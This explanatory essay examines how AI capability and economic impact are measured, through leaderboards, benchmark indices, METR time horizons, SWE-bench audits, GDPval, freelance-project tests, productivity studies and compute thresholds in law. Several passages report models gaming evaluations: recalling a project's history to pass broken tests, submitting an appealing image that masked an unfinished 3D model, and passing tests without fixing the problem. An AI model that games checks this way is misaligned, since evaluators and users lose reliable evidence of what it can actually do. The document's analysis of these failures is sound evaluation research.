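Li and colleagues acknowledge that an answer may be long because it explains its reasoning, in which case the correction penalises a real merit. The correction also covers only the features that somebody thought of. When newer models began writing more emotionally, Arena's *Sentiment Control* added emoji and tone. In May 2026 Arena began counting some votes from a new source and found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. It now corrects for both.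 These corrections are reasonable, but none of them corrects for flattery or confident mistakes, which are harder to count than bullet points.

### Averages of many tests

A composite index combines benchmark scores, so it doesn't depend on voters' taste. One example is the Intelligence Index, a weighted average published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Version 4.0, from January 2026, used ten benchmarks in four equally weighted groups: work as an agent, coding, scientific reasoning and general abilities.

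Equal weights are as much a choice as any others, though they look neutral. If one model scores 80 on coding and 40 on science, and another scores 60 and 58, the first leads by 60 to 59 under equal weights. If science counts for 60% and coding for 40%, the second leads by about 59 to 56. Equal weights also don't give the benchmarks equal influence. If all the leading models score between 88 and 90 on one test and between 10 and 50 on another, the second test almost entirely determines their order.

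The research institute Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index differently. It assumes that every model *m* has one capability *C* and every benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and that

score of *m* on *b* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α_b* (*C_m* − *D_b*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope shows how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch's software finds the values that best fit the scores of about 200 models on about 50 benchmarks. Psychologists use the same method, called item response theory, to compare pupils who sat different exams. It suits AI because few models have taken every benchmark, and old tests are too easy for new models. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common, but the method can still compare them through a chain of other models whose benchmarks overlap.

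In Epoch's index, the data largely determine the weights. A benchmark gets a steep slope, and so more influence on the estimates, when it sharply separates models in much the same order as the other benchmarks do. That makes it a good indicator of whatever the benchmarks have in common, which may have little to do with how much people need the skill it tests. People still choose which benchmarks to include, and if they add ten coding tests, models that are good at coding will rise in the index.

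### Weights without prices

GDP also adds up unlike things, weighting them by market price. If a loaf costs £4 and a phone costs £400, statisticians count the phone as 100 loaves, because people bought the phone when they could have had 100 loaves instead. Rich people influence prices more than poor people do, but statisticians don't have to decide for themselves what a phone is worth.

Percentage points on a physics test have no market price, so the makers of an AI index have to choose the weights themselves, as the makers of the Human Development Index did.

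Prices also change with circumstances, so a good that becomes abundant gets cheaper and loses weight in GDP, as computing did in the earlier example with food. But a benchmark that every model has nearly solved keeps its full weight in an average until somebody removes it. When Artificial Analysis replaced several such tests in version 4.0, the top score fell from 73 to about 50, which could be mistaken for a collapse in capability even though no model had become worse. Epoch's method handles such changes better because it estimates the difficulty of new tests using the results of models run on both old and new ones.

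### Does ten points always mean the same?

In 2026, most researchers debating graphs of AI progress agreed that a model with clearly higher scores is probably better. They disagreed about whether the distances between scores mean anything. Without meaningful distances, a graph can't show that progress is speeding up or that one release was a bigger step than another.

The sceptics are clearly right about single benchmarks. If 50 of the 100 questions on a mathematics test involve quadratic equations, a pupil who learns to solve them in a week may gain up to 50 points, then spend a year on geometry and gain 10. The size of each gain depends on how the examiner happened to distribute the questions.

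The value of a gain also depends on the use. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that improves from 50% to 59% of steps right still has almost no chance of finishing it. A rise from 90% to 99% is also nine points, but it raises the chance of finishing from 12% to 82%.

Arena ratings do have a constant unit, since a lead of 100 points means 64% of the votes at both the top and the bottom of the table. But the ratings measure how often a model wins votes. When two models answer an easy question well, voters have little reason to prefer either, so the ratings may be close even if one model is much better at hard problems. Conversely, a small but visible advantage in every answer can win nearly every vote.

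Epoch treats equal steps on its index as equal steps in capability, though it accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion to the index. The spacing comes from the S-shaped curve in the index's formula. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Other S-shaped curves would fit the scores about as well but space the models somewhat differently. The index's zero point is also arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call one model 10% more capable than another. GPT-5's score went from 2.7 to 150 only because Epoch changed the scale.

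One of the best-known findings about AI progress is that it sped up in 2024. Epoch's index shows the speed-up, which coincides with the arrival of models that reason at length before they answer. But 2024 also brought many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, on which such models do especially well. Benchmarks from 2024 or later have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as older ones. Perhaps the models improved faster, or perhaps the new tests were better at showing the kind of improvement under way. Either would produce a steeper line, so we can't tell which from the scores alone.

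### METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed a unit that everyone already understands. Its researchers collected tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people doing them. They then estimated, for each model, how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The formula is much like Epoch's:

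chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*α*)

where *t* is the time people need and *h* is the horizon. With *h* = 60 minutes and *α* = 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

When METR published the method in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR has since estimated horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later.

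Doubling a model's time horizon doesn't necessarily make it twice as capable, even though minutes have a real zero, so twenty is twice ten, and employers pay for work by the hour, which makes a longer horizon seem to have a market value. Opus 4.6 gained 426 minutes over Opus 4.5, which is more than the whole horizon of Opus 4.5. If capability were proportional to minutes, this one update would have been a bigger advance than everything in AI before it. The same gain was 1.3 doublings, or roughly eight percentage points in the share of METR's tasks that the model completed, because each doubling goes with about six more points.

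The doublings seem the most sensible of these, since the time people need tends to multiply as tasks get harder. A mathematics student might finish a proof in an hour that would take a school leaver months of study, but few people would say the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. On this view, the exponential curve in METR's graph partly reflects how human working time grows with difficulty. The underlying progress looks steady, much like the nearly straight line in Epoch's index.

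The number of minutes also depends on whom METR times. Maintainers of METR's software completed tasks drawn from it about ten times as fast as the outsiders METR had hired to set the standard. A task rated at two hours might take someone who knows the program twelve minutes.

Passing more tasks can also shorten a model's horizon. Opus 4.6 failed a few of the very short tasks, and changing the data so that it passes all of them cuts its horizon by about a quarter. The formula fits a single curve to all the tasks, and without failures on the short ones, that curve drops more steeply and crosses 50% earlier. Most of the shortest tasks come from a separate collection, and METR's trend bends upwards at about the point where models' horizons move beyond that collection to the longer tasks. So METR's graph may show faster progress since 2024 for the same reason as Epoch's, and the two graphs confirm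 each other less strongly than they appear to.

METR has warned against most of the common misreadings of its horizon. A model may finish a four-hour task in minutes, so the horizon doesn't measure how long it can work unattended. The horizon refers to a 50% success rate, and the one for 80% is several times shorter. METR estimates it mainly from software tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and horizons in other fields can be very different. The estimates for the best models are very uncertain, because METR has few tasks long enough to be difficult for them. When it first published a figure for Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 6 to 98 hours.

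METR also cautions that a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of an employee's work. The people METR timed were new to each task, and the tasks needed little background. An employee relies on months of accumulated knowledge about the company's software, its customers and what colleagues mean by vague requests.

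## Tests and counts of paid work, from SWE-bench to GDPval

Exams and votes are only indirect evidence of whether AI can do an employee's work. Researchers can get more direct evidence by giving models tasks from real jobs and judging the results, or by counting what employees produce once they have the models. Much of both kinds of evidence comes from programming, where a computer can check a lot of the work by running it.

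### How SWE-bench Verified grades a fix

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository, often on the website GitHub. Someone who finds a fault describes it there in an "issue". A programmer who wants to fix it submits a proposed set of changes, called a pull request, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the code.

The benchmark SWE-bench, released in 2023, is built from issues that programmers had already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes its own fix. Software then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. The second passes on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the change hasn't broken anything else the tests cover. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

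In one task, Django, a toolkit for building websites, searched its database for a user even when nobody had entered a username. The human fix was two lines that make the login function stop early if the username or password is missing. A test of the first kind might call the function without a username and check that it doesn't search the database, while a test of the second kind might check that real users can still log in.

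Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were unfair, so OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of them and kept 500. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents these 500 as a more reliable test of whether models can solve "real-world software issues".

A good fix normally passes fair tests, but the tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. A change can pass them all and still be hard to read, ignore the project's conventions or fail in an untested case. Maintainers run tests too, but they also read the code before merging it.

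### Why OpenAI stopped reporting scores

A good fix to a test can also fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

In about 49 tasks, the tests required details that were not in the issue. For example, the tests for one task load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In about 26 other tasks, the tests checked for extra features. One of these tasks came from a pull request that fixed three problems, but the model was given a description of only one.

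The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score about 84%. Over the previous six months, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9%. This may have been because the leading models were running out of fair tasks to solve, rather than because AI progress was slowing.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option called `edit_only` that the issue didn't mention, and the model's reasoning shows that it drew on information about a later version of Django that includes the option. Knowing the project's history mainly helped the model guess what the tests required here, though such knowledge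 is also useful to a programmer.

OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected better programming, and stopped reporting them. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Would the maintainers merge it?

OpenAI's audit was mostly about good code that fails the tests, while METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon graph, investigated how much of the code that passes is good. For its *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 AI-written fixes. The fixes covered 95 of the 500 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Without knowing who had written each fix, the maintainers said whether they would merge it or ask for changes.

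METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes to see how strict the maintainers were. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, although the projects had merged all 47. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the models scored 35 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, or 24 points lower after the adjustment. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed. They objected to some for poor style and to others for breaking code elsewhere in the project. Some fixes passed every test without solving the problem.

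To check whether maintainers were rejecting fixes only over finishing touches, METR also counted a fix as a success if its reviewer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being ready. About 85% of the human fixes met this lower standard, but the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the automatic tests.

The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would normally revise the code after a review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems, and doesn't claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study is Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it is out of date as a measure of current models. The study still shows that a score of 60% did not mean a model could resolve 60% of a project's issues without help.

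The two investigations seem to disagree about how often the tests reject good code because they examined different kinds of failures. METR's maintainers also reviewed fixes that had failed the tests, and found an acceptable one for only one issue out of 27. Some of those fixes came from weaker models, whose code was often just wrong. OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that a strong model kept failing, where one would expect to find faulty tests. As models improve, they make fewer ordinary mistakes, so faulty tests account for a larger share of their remaining failures.

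In a 2025 trial, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they used AI, even though the best models could already solve about half of SWE-bench Verified. METR's later result may help explain this. If a large share of passing code still needs work, checking and repairing it could use up the time the model saves.

### The tests that came next

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended a harder test of the same type, SWE-bench Pro. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later that year OpenAI audited this test too, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

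If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most about 70%. The best score is higher than that, so the leading model must have passed some broken tasks. Some tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Others are too strict, but a model may still pass them by guessing or remembering what they require.

Researchers at UC Berkeley got perfect scores on six benchmarks for AI agents, and about 98% on a seventh, without solving a single task, according to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026).

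Developers now use several newer coding tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) published these scores in September:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench v4.0 | 37% | 56% |
| SWE-Atlas-QnA | 54% | 62% |
| DeepSWE | 72% | 68% |
| Coding Agent Index (combined) | 55 | 62 |

Claude Fable 5.1 also scored 62 on the combined index. GPT-6 Astra, the newer of the two models in the table, did much better on Terminal-Bench but slightly worse on DeepSWE. Someone who saw only one of these tests could conclude that OpenAI's models had improved greatly or not at all, depending on which one.

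### GDPval and office work

Most paid work has no tests that a computer can run. For such work, OpenAI built GDPval, in which experts compare a model's output with a professional's.

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. From each sector they chose about five occupations, those with the highest total pay among the ones done mostly on a computer. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, according to GPT-4o, with more weight on important and frequent tasks. This gave 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year.

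Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to look up the required standards and follow them in preparing a quotation from a price list. In another, a supervisor at a private investigation firm has to turn two field reports into one report on an insurance claim.

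For the 220 tasks that OpenAI has published, other experts in the same occupation read the request and ranked unlabeled versions of the finished work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The graders could sometimes guess the source of a version, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two human graders agreed 71% of the time.

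In the first results, the experts judged Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. It did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, as Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*.

Because the score counts ties as well as wins, a model that is exactly as good as the professional will score above 50% if graders call any ties. If they call a tie in 20% of cases, for example, each side wins 40%, and the model wins or ties 60% of the time. GPT-5.2 Pro did much better than that, with 60% wins, 14% ties and 26% losses.

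Even so, an employer shouldn't expect three quarters of the work to disappear. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how much time an expert would save by trying the model once, checking the result and redoing the task if it wasn't good enough:

expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H*

Here *M* is the time the model takes, *R* is the time the expert needs to review its work, *w* is the chance that the work is good enough, and *H* is the time the expert would need to do the task alone. On average, *H* was 404 minutes and *R* was 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, so it was 90 times as fast as a person. The last two rows of this table apply the formula to higher success rates, assuming GPT-5's speed:

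| Chance that the work is good enough | Expected time | Speed compared with working alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% (GPT-4o) | 464 minutes | 0.87 times |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |
| 74% | 219 minutes | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 114 minutes | 3.6 times |

An expert using GPT-4o would have worked more slowly than one without it. Even if the model never failed, the expert would be only 3.6 times as fast, because almost all the remaining time would be spent checking. The formula probably understates the models' usefulness a little, since it assumes that the expert throws away every inadequate attempt. Other experts who reviewed the GPT-5 work that lost to a human's most often called it acceptable but weaker. But they rated about 3% of these failures as catastrophic, for example because following them would harm someone, and the formula ignores the damage such a mistake would do.

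### What GDPval leaves out

GDPval excludes manual work, and also office work that depends on talking to people, using a company's own software or knowing things that nobody has written down. Each request comes with everything the model needs, whereas an employee often has to find out what the boss wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse.

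The name is misleading too. The researchers used GDP to help choose the sectors, but the score isn't a share of GDP. Each occupation supplies the same number of tasks, however many people work in it. A score of 74% doesn't mean that AI can produce 74% of anything statisticians count, or even do 74% of the work in these 44 occupations.

The designers have a good reason to test models directly, since growth figures may not show the effects of an AI ability until long after it exists. GDPval can detect that ability earlier, but it doesn't show whether anyone uses it.

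### Whole freelance projects

In October 2025, the same month as the GDPval paper, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test on which AI did far worse. It has 240 projects, most of which freelancers had completed for clients on the website Upwork. The projects include architectural drawings, product animations, music and small video games. The average project had taken 29 hours and cost $633, though half had taken 11.5 hours or less.

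The model gets the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Three people then compare this work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The best system, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects, completing $1,720 worth of work out of a possible $143,991.

Many failures were obvious. About 18% of the deliverables had corrupt or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete. One model produced an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The models did better at tasks such as mixing audio, designing logos and writing code for interactive charts.

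Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, developed the index with the company Scale AI. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5.

Some of this improvement may come from a better set-up. The first models had an hour per project and little professional software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 applications, and a second copy of the model that criticised the work until it passed. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while the other two had $50. The center reasonably wanted to find out what each model could do with adequate resources, but as a result the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% doesn't measure the models' progress alone.

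The center also tried to replace its human judges with an AI. It adjusted the AI judge until its average score for four earlier systems matched the human judges' average of about 3%. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9%, almost three times the score from human judges, and Opus 4.8 18.8%, more than twice the score from human judges. GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and unfinished. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current models aren't very good at using 3D software.

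The automatic judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. Like a nation's GDP, it was useful for ranking but much less useful for measuring the gaps. Human judges are slow and expensive, so it is very tempting to use a cheap automatic one, even though its mistakes grow as the models improve.

### Why the two tests disagreed

In 2025, GPT-5 scored 39% on GDPval and 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index, so the difference can't come from using different models.

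Stricter grading doesn't explain much of it either. In both tests, people compare the model's work with a professional's, and the model needs at least a tie.

Project length looks like a better explanation, since the projects take four times as long on average. On GDPval, the models did worse on longer tasks. But in the Center for AI Safety's newer results, success didn't fall as projects got longer, so the center could not calculate a time horizon like METR's. A model can write a program in minutes that would take a person many hours, but fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

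That leaves the kind of work as the most likely cause. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, and the typical result is a document or spreadsheet. Mazeika and colleagues chose projects that judges could inspect by looking or listening, which favoured design, video and 3D modelling. They left out work such as back-end programming because it was hard to evaluate in a web browser. Brand and Burnham add that the software available to the models was poorly suited to such projects. Photoshop doesn't run on the Linux system provided, so the models used less capable programs.

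Neither sample is a fair cross-section of paid work. In late 2025 the scores showed that models were good at self-contained documents and bad at multimedia projects, and an employer would still have had to work out how much of each her staff produced. A newspaper could have cited one careful study to report that AI was almost as good as professionals, or the other to report that it could do almost none of their work, but either headline would have been a misreading.

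Brand and Burnham expect models with high scores on both tests to change these jobs without replacing the people in them. Workers would spend less time producing things and more time deciding what to ask the models for and checking the results.

### An order to double output

Some companies already measure what their employees produce with AI. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured productivity by merged pull requests per engineer per month.

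Counting pull requests seems to encourage cheating, since an engineer could triple her count by splitting one change into three, without doing any more work. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, checked whether this happened, using the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, a rise of 109%.

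Several findings suggest that most of this was real work:

- Output rose only slightly when the company announced the target. The gain began when each developer started using AI, and grew with use.
- Pull requests became larger. The median went from 35 changed lines to 61, and very small ones became less common.
- New features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests as a whole, so developers weren't padding their totals with routine maintenance.
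- Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain.

The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change did not rise either. If developers had rushed out bad code to meet the target, the company would probably have undone more of it.

The evidence against splitting is strong, but it doesn't show how much the extra code was worth. AI can write long code as easily as short code, and METR's maintainers sometimes rejected AI-written fixes for poor style. A larger pull request may contain more useful work or just more lines. Reverts are also a crude sign of quality, because a change is reverted only if somebody notices a fault and withdraws the whole change. He and colleagues accept that their figures could miss faults that appear later and code that is hard to maintain.

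It is also unclear how much of the doubling AI caused. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change over the same period among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after she starts using AI, while her coworkers go from 20 to 22. Her output is now 26/22 of theirs, so the estimated gain from AI is 18%. With this kind of comparison, they estimate that AI raised output by about 46% at the level of use in April 2026.

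The rest of the increase reached all developers at once. AI may have caused some of that too, for example through automatic code review, so He and colleagues put its total effect between 1.5 and 2.09 times. Two stricter methods gave smaller and less certain estimates of the gain from adopting AI, 14% and 18%, though these probably understate an effect that grows over time. Conditions at the company were also unusually favorable to AI, because it didn't limit spending on the tools and had many new repositories, where the gains were largest.

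Reviewers could not keep up. The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. The company increasingly relied on AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
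| An automatic review | 19% | 84% |

The official measure counted a pull request that a colleague had studied for an hour the same as one she had approved without comment.

### From code to software that people use

A pull request is only a step towards a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through to finished software. They matched each developer who started using AI with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how the output of the two changed.

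They looked at three generations of tools, which are autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. Autocomplete raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40%. With all three kinds of tool together, commits rose by 180%, but the effect shrank towards the end of the process:

| What Demirer and colleagues counted | Output with all three kinds of tool |
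| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A release is a version of the software packaged for people to use. Someone who measured productivity in lines of code would conclude that AI had made these developers 17 times as productive, while someone who counted releases would put the gain at 30%.

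Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the "weak links" idea that Jones and Tonetti applied to the whole economy. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and prepare the release, and more code is a poor substitute for that effort. The paper estimates an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, where zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. If code *A* and human effort *H* have equal weight, which is an assumption for this example, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

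output = (½ *A*⁻³ + ½ *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

With *A* and *H* both at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output by 21%. Multiplying it by ten raises output by just under 26%, and no amount of code can raise it by more than 26%. If people's effort doubles along with the code, output doubles. In such a process, a better code-writing model soon stops making much difference unless it can also take over some of the later work.

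The number of releases is also an imperfect measure of final output. A team that publishes a new version every month will have twelve releases a year however much code its programmers write, but each release may contain more improvements than before. The true gain could therefore be greater than 30%.

But figures on use suggest that it isn't enormous. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in the Apple and Google app stores and the Chrome Web Store, but total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied. A growing share of new apps find almost no users. The apps may be worse, or people may not have discovered them yet, and the data can't distinguish between the two. People also have limited time to spend on apps. A better calendar app that replaces an older one makes its users better off without adding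 to total use.

### Leaderboards for using AI

Some companies instead measure an input to the work, ranking employees on internal leaderboards by how many tokens they use. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers usually pay for models by the token. The leaderboards are meant to encourage employees to try AI tools.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the heaviest users of AI roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing. But productive developers may use more AI because they do more work, in which case making everyone else use more won't make them as productive.

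A token count measures what goes into the work, and an employee can raise it without producing anything. She can leave an agent running overnight on a task nobody needs, or have it read the whole repository before changing one line. Working efficiently can lower her rank. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra averaged 24 steps per GDPval task, while Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 60. An employee who switched to a model that takes fewer steps would probably use fewer tokens for the same result.

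Even without a leaderboard, spending can grow much faster than output. At He's company, average spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer a month. Pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold over the same period, so each one cost more than ten times as much in tokens. The spending may still be worthwhile, since $856 is far less than an engineer's monthly pay, but a manager who saw only the token count would have thought the company was getting twenty times as much from AI.

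### Gaming or a bottleneck?

When an early measure such as lines of code rises much faster than the final result, people may be gaming the measure, or something later in the process may be holding back real gains, and the totals can look the same in either case.

Gaming, unlike a bottleneck, needs a motive. Most of the developers in the GitHub study had little to gain from making more commits, so a bottleneck more naturally explains the pattern there. The engineers with the doubling target did have a motive, but their output followed their AI use much more closely than it followed the announcement. The clearest examples of scores achieved without doing the work come from tests, namely the Berkeley team's results and GPT-5.5's bathroom picture. We can't infer from either how often models do this in ordinary use.

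The two explanations also predict different results from hiring more reviewers. If the additional code is good and only waiting for review, releases should increase. If much of it is padding, the new reviewers will mostly send it back. A company could get some evidence without hiring anyone by having experienced engineers carefully read a hundred pull requests that people approved without comment.

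## Training compute as the legal mark of a powerful model

A model has no test scores until someone has trained it, but lawmakers want some safety rules to apply earlier than that. Several laws therefore identify powerful models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train a model. For a typical language model this is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

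so a model with 100 billion parameters needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train on 10 trillion tokens. The laws use thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed carries out 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about a year to reach 10²⁶.

### Why lawmakers count operations

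Researchers had found regular relations, called scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and how well it predicted text. Models that predicted text better also tended to be better at other tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if criminals misuse it, and more people will depend on it, so Heim and Koessler treat training compute as a rough sign of risk as well as ability.

Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and so knows in advance whether the rules will apply. A company that rents out the chips can confirm the total without seeing the model. Training on this scale costs so much that universities and small companies mostly stay below the threshold. Two experts could argue for years about whether a model is dangerous, but they should roughly agree on how many operations went into it. (There was no standard way of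 counting them in 2024, but the largest training runs were growing fourfold a year, so small differences in method hardly mattered.)

Heim and Koessler also think the threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute will normally get a weaker and less dangerous model. But this holds only for a given set of training methods.

### A presumption in Europe, a definition in California

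Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model whose training takes more than 10²⁵ operations "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities", and therefore to pose systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is equally capable. The developer of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission can enforce them from August 2026.

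President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of safety tests. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the order had two complementary definitions of the models it covered. One described dangerous abilities in words, and the other was the compute threshold, which the Commerce Department could replace. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

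California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model whose training used "computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations" (as reproduced by CounselStack). The total includes computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers. Developers of frontier models must publish a report on each one before or when they release it. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

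| Rule | Operations | What the number does | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Creates a presumption that the developer can rebut | In force |
| US executive order | 10²⁶ | Triggered reporting until officials set other conditions | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Defines a frontier model | In force |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ | Would define a frontier model | Bill, introduced in July 2026 |

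Suppose testers find that a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations can help someone make a biological weapon. In Europe the model is already above the threshold, and if it were below, the Commission could use the test results to designate it. In California the model is not a frontier model, whatever the tests show, and its developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report incidents involving it, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). European law treats compute as a sign that a model is powerful, while California law treats it as what makes a model powerful, much as the Texarkana contractors treated a test score as learning.

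A definition does have an advantage over a presumption, because nobody has to go to court over what a model can do. Another weakness of Europe's arrangement is that it covers models below the threshold only if officials notice them and act.

California's legislators knew that the compute threshold might go out of date. They included a finding in the law that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future. Starting by January 1, 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to change the definition, but it cannot make the change itself. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definitions, but legislators removed that power, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

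The federal bill in the table, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), copies California's number but is less flexible, because a new official in the Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it. This is even though the official would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are normally a reason to lower it. The bill would also override SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois, as the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains.

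### Getting more from each operation

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, through better data, better model designs and better training methods. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put these gains at about sixfold a year. If that rate continues, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations now will take much less later:

| Years later | Operations for the same result |
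| --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ |

After about 15 months, a developer could build an equally capable model without reaching even the European threshold. Heim and Koessler foresaw the problem, but thought the relation between compute and risk might shift gradually. A sixfold yearly gain in efficiency is fast by the standards of legislation. That estimate is an average, though, and relies on a capability index that has the usual weaknesses. Efficiency at one dangerous skill, such as designing a virus, could improve faster or more slowly.

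Whether the threshold should fall depends on its purpose. If lawmakers want to catch every model that could help with a biological weapon, they have to lower it as fast as methods improve. If they want to catch only the few most advanced models, they may have to raise it, because the leading developers also buy more chips. SB 53 refers to both aims, since it concerns catastrophic risk but is meant to spare companies behind the frontier.

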